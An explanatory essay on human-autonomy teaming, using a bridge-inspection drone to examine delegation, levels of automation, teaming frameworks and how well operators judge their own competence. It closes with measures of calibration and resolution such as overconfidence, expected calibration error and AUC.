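# Human-autonomy teaming and the operator's knowledge of their own competence

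## Human-autonomy teams and the work of an operator

In human-autonomy teaming, people and partly self-directed machines depend on one another to reach a shared goal. Examples include a pilot flying beside an uncrewed aircraft and, on a smaller scale, an engineer inspecting a bridge with a drone. Usually one person, the operator, assigns work to the machine, supervises it and can take the work back. The operator therefore keeps deciding who should do which part of the job, and can decide wrongly even when both the operator and the machine are good at their tasks.

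### A drone at a bridge

Bridge owners have practical reasons to use drones. When the engineering firm Stantec used drones to inspect the O'Callaghan–Tillman Bridge, beside the Hoover Dam, its climbers no longer had to rappel down every approach column. According to Informed Infrastructure's *Off Rope! Drones for Bridge Inspection Increase Safety, Decrease Costs*, the drones cut inspection time by about half, and the Nevada transport department put the saving at $40,000.

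Suppose the drone works like one that researchers at Duke University set up for a training experiment. The university's *Interface Overview* describes two ways of flying it from a tablet. In manual control, the operator watches a live camera picture and moves two on-screen joysticks. The left joystick controls height and heading, and the right one moves the drone forwards, backwards and sideways. In the other mode, the operator presses points on a map and sets a height for each, and the tablet links these waypoints into a route. One button starts the route, another makes the drone stop and hold its position, and a third lands it.

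An inspection with this drone might go as follows. The operator marks waypoints along a row of columns and starts the route, which assigns the flying to the machine. While the drone flies, the operator monitors its icon on the map and the battery reading. At a joint where last year's inspectors found rust, the operator pauses the route and takes over by opening what the Duke team called inspection mode. The camera picture replaces the map, and the joysticks appear. After taking a few photographs, the operator returns to the map and restarts the route, which hands the flying back to the machine.

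Taking over from the automation is delicate because the operator has to judge whether they or the drone will do better at a particular joint that day. In a gusty wind, a drone that holds its position automatically may do so better than a person with two joysticks. Sometimes, though, the drone's plan stops working. The Duke experiment created this situation in a mock-up of a damaged reactor building. According to Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, each participant flies in to read a control panel, hears an explosion, and finds that the way in no longer works as a way out, so a participant who flew in by waypoints cannot return by reversing them.

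### Automation, autonomy and teammates

Automation performs a function within preset limits, without continuous input from an operator. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) with military teams in mind. The report defines an autonomous system as one that can also respond to situations its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. A drone that flies from waypoint to waypoint is automated. If it met a crane parked across its route and worked out a detour that no programmer had foreseen, it would be closer to autonomous.

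The line between the two is blurry. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that all these machines run on deterministic algorithms, and conclude that the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder". In their example, a pilot sets an autopilot's heading about as casually as one picks a floor in a lift, but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily check what the autopilot is doing, whereas relying on a wingman means expecting help in circumstances nobody can specify in advance.

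Describing a machine as autonomous is more useful when the description specifies what it is autonomous from and for which task. The National Academies give the example of space hardware that puts itself into a safe mode when it detects certain faults. It has high autonomy for protecting itself and perhaps very little for anything else.

A machine counts as a teammate rather than a tool only if it operates with some independence and if its work and the people's work depend on each other. An infantry soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but the National Academies do not count these as team members, because they have no interdependent part in the work. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) adds the condition that the operators perceive and accept the machine as a full member. Researchers still dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for any machine.

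By these standards the bridge drone is barely a teammate, because it only follows a list of points. But anyone who can switch an autopilot on and off already has to decide when to let it fly, whether or not the machine counts as a teammate. Older research on plain automation therefore applies directly to human-autonomy teams, and much of the evidence about operators comes from it.

### Supervisory control, levels of automation and delegation

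An operator who gives a machine goals or waypoints and monitors it, instead of steering it directly, is exercising supervisory control. The term once described people managing people. According to the National Academies, two researchers used it in 1934 for the division of functions among workers in a production team. It now describes a supervisor who sets the overall goals, watches whether operations are proceeding normally, diagnoses difficulties and steps in when something goes wrong.

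How much the supervisor leaves to the machine is the level of automation: the amount of control or authority that the machine has over a given task. Researchers have published many scales of these levels. A made-up one for the search for cracks could run like this:

1. The operator flies along the columns and looks for cracks unaided.
2. Software marks possible cracks on the screen, and the operator decides which ones deserve a closer look and flies there.
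3. The software proposes a closer look, and the drone flies there once the operator approves.
4. The drone flies there unless the operator stops it within ten seconds.
5. The drone picks the spots, flies to them and takes the photographs, and the operator reads the results afterwards.

The step from level 3 to level 4 reverses the effect of inattention. A distracted operator holds up the work at level 3, but in effect agrees to it at level 4.

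Some critics object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable parts and permanently fix the division of work between them. According to the National Academies, defenders reply that levels can change from moment to moment, and that the scales at least give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. The bridge drone supports the defenders' first point, since its level changes whenever the operator pauses the route.

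In adaptable automation the operator changes the level of automation, while in adaptive automation the system changes it in response to a trigger, such as an event or a drop in the operator's performance. The US Air Force has an adaptive system in its fighter aircraft that takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. With adaptable automation, operators can see a change coming because they make it. In the few studies that compare the two approaches, adaptable automation generally does better on workload and performance. However, an operator may be too busy to make the change, and the choice depends entirely on the operator's judgement.

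Choosing a level in this way is a form of delegation, in which the operator hands a task to the machine but can still set its limits and take it back. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) describes this as part of the purpose of such teams, where people delegate tasks to autonomous agents and keep control of the overall mission.

The National Academies distinguish four degrees of delegation, from most to least detailed. In the first, the operator specifies every movement with joysticks. In the second, the operator programs each waypoint and its height. The third borrows the "playbook" of team sports: the operator picks a ready-made behaviour, such as "circle this column", perhaps sets the distance and maximum height, and leaves the remaining choices to the drone. In the fourth, the operator states only a goal, such as "photograph every joint on the north side".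 Experiments have found that playbooks reduce workload, even in conditions the plays were not designed for. The committee worries that an operator who specifies less may also know less about what the machine is doing, and so fail to intervene when needed.

### Fewer tasks, and harder ones

Giving a task to a machine usually changes the rest of the person's job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, built their model on the observation that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Cummings, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements*, make a similar point about drones. They write that advanced autonomy often only partly replaces people in low-level tasks and turns them into supervisors, although industries often expect it to replace them.

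The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the result in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which tend to be routine, and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets less practice at the routine tasks. When the automation reaches its limits, the operator has to work out what has happened and control the machine by hand, often under a heavy workload and with rusty skills. At the bridge, the drone flies itself along the easy columns, and the operator takes over with the joysticks when the satellite signal drops out under the deck or the wind pushes the drone towards the steel.

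Aviation gives some idea of how much unscripted work people have to do. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA-led paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, gives figures for major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in more than 45 percent of those cases no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction. Because the figures cover only incidents that ended well, they can't be used to estimate how often pilots fail at such work. They do show that pilots do work that a designer cannot simply write down in advance and automate.

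Automation weakens the operator's attention as well as their skill. The more reliable it is, the less reason the operator has to watch it and the freer they are to do something else. One consequence is what researchers call the lumberjack effect (presumably because taller trees fall harder), in which more automation improves results when it works but can worsen them when it fails. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports that people who monitor many military drones at once can get bored and less alert during quiet periods, and can be overwhelmed by the number of aircraft during busy ones. People who monitor robotaxis face the same problem in an emergency.

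The evidence does not show that people cannot supervise machines. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report usually cited for this claim calls people poor *passive* monitors, which is narrower than calling them poor monitors. Some of the failures may come from displays and tasks that fit human attention badly, and designers can change those. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a recent review, finds that greater machine autonomy can help or harm, and that its effects depend largely on how smoothly responsibility shifts and whether the person can still follow what is going on.

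### Relying too much and too little

An operator who can hand tasks to a machine and take them back may over-rely on it, using it where they would have done better themselves, or under-rely on it, not using it where it would have done better. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) earlier called these errors misuse and disuse. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the automation, leaving the operator with whatever is not automated.

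Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give examples of both errors. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree, since a person may use some of an automated system's modes and refuse others.

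Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which are common when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose software checks 1,000 photographs of a bridge, of which 10 show a crack. The software catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, which is about 50. The operator has 59 alarms, and roughly 85 percent are false. After an afternoon of this, many people would stop looking at the alarms and would then miss the 9 real cracks too.

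The terms "misuse" and "disuse" draw attention to what the machine can and cannot do, but deciding who should do the work also depends on how well the operator would do it. Suppose the software, after some improvement, judges 90 of every 100 doubtful photographs correctly. An operator who would get 95 right over-relies on the software by accepting its verdicts over their own, while one who would get 80 right under-relies on it by overruling it. Either operator could understand the software perfectly and still make this mistake by misjudging their own skill.

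Writers on teaming have said far more about what operators need to know about the machine than about what they need to know about themselves. According to the National Academies, a human-AI team can outperform either partner alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on what it provides, and control it in time. All four abilities concern the machine. In a short passage on self-awareness in the same work, the National Academies add that people also need to keep track of their own capabilities, because someone who notices their own fatigue, overload or lack of training can shift a task to a teammate before it goes wrong.

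That passage assumes that people do notice. They may often fail to, and then it matters whether something else can compensate, such as a rule that settles in advance who flies in a strong wind, or a machine that records how well its operator performs. Whether operators must know how good they are before they can safely decide what to hand over depends partly on calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and their actual success rate. It also depends on how often a wrong opinion of one's own ability leads to a wrong decision at the controls.

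## How teaming frameworks define the operator's role

Several agencies and research groups have published frameworks for human-autonomy teaming, which advise designers on how to divide work between people and machines. The frameworks differ on who should make that division. They are largely consistent on what an operator needs to know about the machine, but few cover what operators need to know about themselves.

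### Who assigns the work

NASA gives the operator considerable authority. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues list three principles behind the agency's work. The automation should be transparent enough for operators to understand how it works. Information should flow both ways, so that the operator and the automation can each use what the other has. The operator should keep meaningful control, including the power to override the automation.

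The NASA ground station in their study applies these principles through predefined "plays", a way of delegating that Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed. Each play sets out the steps towards a goal. "Return to Base" sends the chosen drones home, "Emergency Land" sends them to a preset landing site, and "Reconfigure Asset" gives one drone the unfinished route of another. The operator decides when to call a play and for which drones, but whoever wrote the play has already decided who carries out each step. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that designers could automate more of a play's steps as trust in the automation grows. But trust is an attitude to the machine and may not reflect the operator's own skill, so the operator could lose a step that they do better than the machine, or keep one that they do worse.

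*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, collects general requirements from the research literature for engineers to adapt. Under these, the operator must be able to override the automation, take partial or full manual control, and switch between levels of automation. The machine should sense how busy the operator is and adjust its own actions, and designers should consider giving it the final say in some time-critical decisions. But they should also keep it subordinate to the operator at all times. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements may contradict one another, because no single system needs all of them. Engineers therefore have to decide who is in charge in each system.

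The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI by how much it leaves to the person. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels:

- **Level 0:** the system gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the person and no link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person who decides.
- **Level 2:** it decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
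- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Level 2 of EASA's guidance covers teaming. An EASA notice on an earlier draft called this level "human-AI teaming", and the current label is "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". In June 2026 the agency proposed a third issue of the guidance, which would extend it to Level 3. EASA (2026) expects Level 3 to bring operations in which the person is somewhere else or not present at all. A drone that chose which parts of a bridge to photograph while an engineer watched would be at Level 2, and one that inspected the bridge overnight with nobody watching would be at Level 3. The manufacturer sets most of the operator's role before the operator uses the system, and the regulator reviews it.

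The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley also treats the division of work mainly as a matter of design in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), which describes how people oversee autonomous systems. The designer chooses which functions to automate, to what extent and when, although the level of automation for a given task can then shift as needs change.

### A coactive-design table for the bridge

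Most of these schemes assume that each task goes either to the person or to the machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, object that this leaves out how often teammates help each other with the same task. Some of that help is necessary because one party cannot do the task alone, and some is optional because the party could manage alone but would be faster or more reliable with help.

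Both kinds of help require a design that lets each party see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and influence it. Johnson and colleagues call these properties observability, predictability and directability.

Their main tool is a table in which the designer breaks the job into steps and lists what each step requires. The designer then considers different arrangements, each with one party performing the step and others who may support it, and gives every party a colour. For the performer, green means able to do the step, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a supporter, green means that its help could make the work more efficient, yellow that its help could make the work more reliable, orange that the performer needs its help, and red that it cannot help.

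A made-up table for the bridge inspection might look like this. A dash marks an arrangement that makes no sense for the step.

| Step | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rotors balanced | Green | Red | Red | – |
| Fly along the columns | Green | Green: picks a shorter route | Yellow | Yellow: holds position when the operator releases the joysticks |
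| Hold still at a joint in gusty wind | Yellow | Yellow: watches the picture and backs the drone away | Yellow | Yellow: corrects small drifts |
| Fly under the deck without a satellite signal | Orange | Orange: steers | Yellow | Yellow: keeps the height steady |
| Find cracks in the photographs | Yellow | Yellow: checks doubtful photographs | Yellow | Yellow: marks cracks the operator missed |
| Decide whether a crack needs repair | Red | – | Green | Green: fetches last year's photograph |

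Only the drone can balance the rotors, so the designer has to make that function reliable. Under the deck, the drone can fly only if the operator steers, so the operator needs to see where it is, know in advance when it will need help, and be able to direct it. In gusty wind, neither the drone nor the operator is fully reliable. Johnson and colleagues advise that in such cases it is often worth designing for either one to do the task, so that one can try if the other fails.

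Half of the table consists of the designer's judgements about the operator. The method uses what the designer knows about the team members, their capabilities and the expected conditions. A column can stand for a named person or for a role, but a company that sells drones to hundreds of inspectors can only rate the role.

This is a problem in the row about gusty wind. Suppose the drone gets a sharp photograph on 90 of 100 attempts, while operators in the company's trials range from 70 to 95. The table marks the drone and all of these operators yellow, and the designer supports both arrangements and leaves the choice to whoever is flying. An operator who would get 95 should fly manually and one who would get 70 should let the drone fly itself, but the table doesn't distinguish between them. Operators never rate themselves as part of the method, yet its results depend on their opinion of their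 own skill at the steps where the choice is close.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Remote operators had to guide a simulated humanoid robot as it crossed rough ground, connected a hose, and got into, drove and got out of a vehicle. Johnson's team came first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

The hose task shows what the table contributed. The team first tried to automate the grasp with a fixed script, which kept failing because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grasp. In the revised version, the operator could preview each step and then change, repeat or skip it. The team used about 50 scripts over the five runs of the task, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands through a convenient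 virtual arm, but the team thinks it would have failed three of the five runs without being able to control single joints.

A win in one competition is modest evidence for a design method, since the winners may have been better engineers. The team also built its system for its own operator, whose abilities it presumably knew, while most operators work with machines designed by people who have never met them.

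### What the operator has to know

One reason to focus on the operator's knowledge of the machine is that reliable automation weakens the operator's attention, a problem Endsley calls the automation conundrum. Her remedy is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator deciding how far to trust the system should ask four questions, all about the system: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the limits of its programming, and whether its actions will serve the operator's goals.

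Endsley's list of factors that affect trust includes the operator's own ability, under the name self-efficacy. The term usually refers to a person's belief in their ability, which may be mistaken. Endsley uses it to help explain why one person trusts automation more than another, and does not treat it as something the operator has to get right.

The National Academies want people and AI systems that may hand tasks to each other to keep an up-to-date picture of the task, their teammate and themselves. The committee's five objectives for research on awareness in human-AI teams include how an AI system might track its own limits and the state of its human teammate, but none covers how people could come to know their own limits or how well they know them now.

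Coactive design comes close to requiring operators to know their own competence. Observability applies to both parties, so operators have to make their status visible to the machine. One of its examples of useful but optional help is a teammate announcing "I'm running late". Operators can announce that they are struggling only if they have noticed it.

McDermott and colleagues mostly make the machine responsible for assessing the operator. It should detect limits on what the operator can do, watch for signs of overload, and warn of situations in which people often make mistakes. Under their general requirements, operators are never asked to judge their own skill. The interview questions they recommend to designers come closer to this. Designers ask experienced workers to recall a time when they knew they were overloaded and had to ask for help, and to describe work that felt beyond their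 team's expertise. These questions can only uncover cases that workers noticed, so they miss those in which an operator was out of their depth and never realised it.

| Framework | Who assigns the work | What the operator must know about the machine | What the operator must know about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | People and AI, as capabilities and needs change | Its status, performance and likely next actions | Their own capabilities, including the effects of fatigue, overload and poor training |
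| NASA's principles and plays, in Dulchinos and colleagues | The operator calls a play, and its designer assigns the steps | How it works and which goal it is pursuing | No requirement |
| Johnson and colleagues | The designer decides which arrangements to support, and the operator may choose among them | Its status, its likely actions and how to direct it | By implication, their own current status |
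| Endsley | The designer, with shifts during use | Its state, its data, its limits and its fit with the operator's goals | No requirement, though belief in one's own ability affects trust |
| McDermott and colleagues | The operator and sometimes the machine, within the engineer's design | Its reliability, intentions, limits and past performance | No requirement; the machine watches for the operator's limits |
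| EASA | The designer, subject to the regulator's review | Its intended function, assumptions and limits | No requirement in the 2026 conference paper |

Only the National Academies explicitly call for operators to know their own competence. The other frameworks may not do so because they are written for designers, who can change a display but not an operator's opinion of their own flying, or because aviation already has licences and checks that let an employer vouch for a pilot. However, a licence shows only that the pilot was good enough on the day of the test, not whether the same pilot, six hours into a shift, is better than the drone at holding position in the current wind.

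### Teammate or tool

Calling a machine a "teammate", as the frameworks do, arguably overstates what any current machine can do. Neogi and colleagues write that a teammate needs the freedom to act and decide independently, and the ability to scan its surroundings, analyse them, make decisions and learn from the results. They think this is more autonomy than current systems have. People and machines also share responsibility and control less equally than colleagues usually do. McDermott and colleagues hold that people are ultimately accountable for how the system performs, and conclude that people must be able to stop or override it.

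Calling a machine a "teammate" could also do harm. According to Neogi and colleagues, a machine that *appears* able to act independently, adapt and learn can engage people's tendency to cooperate socially. If appearances are enough, people may treat a machine as a teammate before it has a teammate's abilities, and might then expect it to look out for them. A human colleague may notice that an inspector is tired and offer to take over, but a drone that follows waypoints will continue its route whether or not the inspector is tired.

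Defenders of the word "team" usually reply that it gives designers a goal. Neogi and colleagues think that research on human-machine teams should build partly on decades of research on human ones, although they accept that the lessons won't transfer exactly. Johnson and colleagues report that thinking in terms of a team changed what they built. In a robotics competition whose organisers had restricted communication with the robot to encourage autonomous solutions, they accepted a penalty for communicating more so that the operator could stay involved.

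That result supports keeping the operator involved, but not necessarily calling the robot a teammate. Operators would also want a crane to be observable, predictable and directable, so these properties don't make a machine a teammate. Interdependence doesn't either, since Johnson and colleagues count even a railway engine and the cargo car behind it as interdependent. Designers could adopt all of these requirements without using the word "teammate". The stronger reason to be careful with the word is that it may lead operators to expect help that the machine can't give.

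### Whether the operator decides who does what

The argument that safe delegation needs accurate self-assessment assumes that the operator decides who does what. If somebody else decides, the operator's opinion of their own skill matters much less. The assumption fits the bridge inspector, who can pause the route and take the joysticks at any joint. It also fits the person who calls plays at NASA's ground station, though only within the menu the designer provided.

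Even when operators choose freely from a menu, automation can strongly influence their choice. Dulchinos and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with ten certified drone pilots, each of whom supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In half of the trials, the pilots had to notice problems and choose a play unaided. In the other half, an automated assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, explained changes in it on request, and recommended a play once the score reached 50. The recommended play was preselected for the relevant drones, and the pilot could run it, change it or choose another. Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, with and without the assistant. In the simpler trials, one drone's battery drained too fast, and in the more complex ones, bad weather affected all four drones.

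The assistant made no statistically significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. Average workload scores were 20.9 with it and 22.4 without it. Situation awareness scores were 27.3 and 27.4 out of 46, and scores for trust in the automation were 4.55 and 4.33 out of 5. The pilots showed signs of preferring to have the assistant.

The study does not show that the machine's share of the choosing is unimportant. Ten people are enough to detect only a large effect reliably, and the study was exploratory, meant mainly to try out measures for later work. Workload was low in every condition, so the assistant had little to relieve. The scores for workload, awareness and trust in the automation also don't measure whether the pilots judged their own ability correctly. But the set-up does show how an operator can keep the final decision while the machine picks the moment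 and the default answer.

In other cases, the designer decides in advance when the machine takes over. Neogi and colleagues discuss electric aircraft that take off vertically, which are hard to control as they slow down and shift from flying on their wings to hovering on their rotors. Engineers have therefore proposed automated hover modes. One version engages by itself below a certain ground speed, and the pilot has to watch the displays to keep track of the change. At lower levels of control, there may be no choice at all. If the system that controls the individual rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, Neogi and colleagues consider it unclear what, if anything, the pilot could do.

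Organisations make other parts of the decision. A delivery company, subject to the regulator's approval, decides how many drones one person supervises, what information that person receives and when they must check it. These choices can affect whether a team detects a problem. Neogi and colleagues describe a computer simulation by researchers at Pennsylvania State University of a day of drone deliveries, with five electric vehicles making 60 flights. One vehicle had a weakening battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied how information was spread across the team and when monitoring took place. No form of monitoring detected the battery problem perfectly, and accuracy varied significantly with both factors. Monitoring also added to everyone's workload. The simulation contained no real people, so it can't show how human supervisors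 would behave, but it suggests that a supervisor could miss a weakening battery because of a monitoring schedule that someone else set.

Sometimes the machine reassigns tasks itself. The fighter aircraft that takes over to avoid hitting the ground does so without the pilot delegating control. McDermott and colleagues recommend a system that senses overload and takes on more of the work, which would reassign tasks based on its own estimate of the operator's workload. At EASA's Level 3, there may be no operator present to reassign tasks.

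The premise is therefore true only if the designer has left more than one workable arrangement, the organisation permits the operator to switch between them, and there is time to do so. When these conditions are not met, a weaker version is often still true, because the operator can decide whether to take work back even without having assigned it. Neogi and colleagues point out that this power is useful only if the pilot has enough situation awareness, time and skill. An engineer who counts on the pilot as a safeguard has to estimate that skill when analysing the hazards and allow for the possibility that it has faded.

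The pilot then has to make the same estimate of their own skill during flight. If a rotor controller fails, that estimate makes no difference, because there may be nothing for the pilot to take over. During a bridge inspection, an inspector who overrates their manual flying skill can switch off automation that was holding the drone steady.

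## Competence, confidence and self-assessment, and how they are measured

An inspector overrates their manual flying if they expect to succeed more often than they actually do. Researchers can measure both the expected and the actual success rate, but the everyday words for them overlap. An operator can also judge one of their skills accurately and misjudge another.

### Competence and beliefs about it

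Competence is how reliably someone performs a given task under given conditions, as measured from outside. A pilot who holds a drone steady on 95 of 100 attempts in still air may manage only 60 in gusts, and a single figure for "flying" would hide the difference. The measurement also has to exclude the machine's contribution. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, observes that a novice with an AI tool can produce work that looks like an expert's, because the tool supplies part of the competence. If a drone corrects small drifts while an inspector flies it, the sharpness of the inspection photographs shows how well the two perform together, so the correction has to be turned off to measure how well the inspector flies.

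Self-assessment is a person's judgement of their own competence, either for a type of task ("I'm good in wind") or for the current case ("I can hold it at this joint, now"). It counts as self-knowledge only if it matches their measured competence. Self-confidence is the felt or stated certainty of doing well, warranted or not. In experiments, the same number often represents both self-assessment and self-confidence, because researchers ask for a percentage and treat it as the person's confidence.

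Lee and See place trust in the machine in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, then to intentions, then to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour at the end, and trust does not guarantee it: an operator may trust the autopilot and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Self-confidence is a separate influence on the same behaviour, and some researchers predict reliance from trust minus self-confidence. Situation awareness is different again. An inspector may see perfectly well that a gust is about to push the drone into the steel and be unable to fly it clear. (People can also misjudge their own situation awareness.)

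Competence, self-assessment and self-confidence can differ in the same person. A skilled but anxious pilot might succeed on 95 of 100 attempts and yet feel sure, every time, that she is about to crash. If she has kept a log, she may well answer "95 percent" when asked how often she succeeds. Her competence is high and her self-assessment is accurate, but her self-confidence is low, and if she acts on the feeling she will hand the drone a job that she does better.

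A novice might announce that he can bring the drone out from under the deck without a satellite signal, and then do it. One attempt is little evidence of how often he would succeed or whether he knows his own ability. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) points out that an accurate self-report may reflect good insight or a lucky guess. If he would succeed only three times in ten, his certainty was unwarranted even though he succeeded this time.

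An expert whose skill has faded makes a different mistake by relying on an outdated judgment of that skill. Suppose she flew by hand for years and has used waypoints ever since. Her opinion of her manual flying was accurate when she formed it, and she has seen no evidence of a decline since then, so she can be wrong without being vain or careless.

### Three competences at the controls

An operator who works with a machine can misjudge at least three of their own competences: doing the task by hand, monitoring the machine well enough to notice when it is going wrong, and taking over in time to recover the situation.

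An operator's skill at manual flying can differ widely from their ability to take over from automation. In a made-up example, an inspector flying by hand from the start holds the drone steady on 95 of 100 attempts. When the drone is flying itself and begins to drift towards a column, the inspector notices soon enough in 70 percent of cases, and in 80 percent of those regains control before contact. The inspector therefore prevents contact in 56 percent of drifts (0.7 × 0.8). An inspector who assumes their 95 percent success rate also applies to taking over overestimates their ability to prevent contact by 39 percentage points, even if they judge their manual flying correctly.

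Manual skill matters when deciding who should be flying now, while monitoring and takeover skill affect whether the machine can safely fly with the operator as the backup.

Operators get different amounts of evidence about how well they fly manually, notice drift and take over from the automation. Manual flying gives constant feedback. An operator who misses a drift that does no harm gets no sign of the miss, and so can go on missing drifts while believing they catch them all. Takeovers are rare, and a few successes are weak evidence of competence, because an operator who would fail three times in ten still has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding at five in a row.

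### Overconfidence and calibration

The simplest measure of a person's error is:

**overconfidence = mean confidence − rate of success**

An inspector whose stated confidence averages 85 percent and who succeeds on 70 percent of attempts is overconfident by 15 points. If average confidence minus the success rate is negative, the inspector is underconfident.

This can miss large errors that cancel out, so researchers also check calibration at each level of confidence. They group a person's attempts by stated confidence, such as about 90 percent or about 80 percent, and find the success rate in each group. A chart of the results is called a reliability diagram. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the chart in one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between each group's success rate and its mean confidence, ignoring the gap's sign and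 weighting each group by its share of all attempts. An error of zero means that the two matched in every group.

"Overconfidence" has other meanings in the literature. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish between overestimating one's own performance, overplacing oneself relative to other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their score while believing that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. An operator deciding whether to delegate needs to compare their own success rate with the machine's, not with their colleagues', so overestimation matters most here.

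### Resolution, and two calibrated operators

Ruth and Colin each fly the same 20 manoeuvres by hand, and each succeeds on 14. Before every manoeuvre, Ruth puts her chance of success at 70 percent. Colin puts his at 90 percent for ten of them and succeeds on nine, and at 50 percent for the other ten and succeeds on five. Both are perfectly calibrated, so neither is overconfident.

They now get a machine that succeeds 80 percent of the time on any of these manoeuvres. Ruth always expects to do worse than that, so she hands over all 20 and can expect 16 successes. Colin keeps the ten he is sure of and hands over the other ten. He can expect nine successes from his own ten and eight from the machine's, for a total of 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. Ruth cannot do the same, because she cannot tell from her confidence which manoeuvres to keep.

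Unlike Ruth, Colin has resolution, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. One measure of resolution is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of successes above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of failures above it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

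Colin has 14 successes and six failures, which make 84 possible pairs of one success and one failure. In 45 pairs, his confidence was 90 percent for the success and 50 percent for the failure. In 34 his confidence was equal, and in five the failure had the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so his AUC is (45 + 17) / 84, or about 0.74. All of Ruth's pairs are ties, so her AUC is 0.5.

The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so an operator can have good resolution but very poor calibration. Two more operators, Nadia and Tom, fly the same manoeuvres with the same results. Everyone in the table hands over any manoeuvre they rate below 80 percent.

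| Operator | Confidence on the ten easier manoeuvres (nine succeed) | Confidence on the ten harder ones (five succeed) | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUC | Success after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Colin | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Nadia | 95% | 85% | 20 points | 20 points | 0.74 | 70% |
| Tom | 50% | 90% | 0 | 40 points | 0.26 | 65% |

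Nadia can tell her good manoeuvres from her bad ones as well as Colin can tell his, but she never delegates because she rates all of them above the machine's 80 percent. Tom is not overconfident overall, but he flies the half of his manoeuvres that he should delegate and delegates the rest. He would do better to fly everything himself.

Colin's advantage also depends on the machine being equally good at everything. If it succeeds on all ten of the easier manoeuvres but only six of the harder ones, its average is still 80 percent, but Colin's plan now yields 9 + 6 = 15 successes, one fewer than the 16 he would get by handing over every manoeuvre. He needs to know where the machine is strong as well as where he is. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that tracks a particular function, or the machine's capability at a particular moment, rather than the system as a whole.

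Ma and colleagues argue that appropriate reliance needs this case-by-case judgement, and propose labelling a wrong answer given with high confidence as overconfident and a right answer given with low confidence as underconfident. The labels are convenient for studying where decisions go wrong, but they are a poor test of a person's calibration, which is a property of many attempts. By this standard Colin is underconfident on the five 50 percent manoeuvres that succeeded, although half of his 50 percent manoeuvres should succeed if his estimates are right.

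Many experiments ask people to rate their confidence after they have answered. A pilot may feel a manoeuvre going wrong and rate it accurately a second later. That rating shows insight, but it comes too late to help the pilot decide whether to delegate the manoeuvre.

Resolution is also hard to compare between people of different skill, because someone with little idea of the right answer has little to go on in judging whether they got it. McIntosh and colleagues address this with two measures on the same scale. The first, d′, is how well a person tells the right option from the wrong one. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, the share of the available information that reaches the confidence judgement. A person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an efficiency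 of 0.75. An inexperienced operator might be fully efficient and still have poor resolution, and their ability to delegate selectively depends on resolution.

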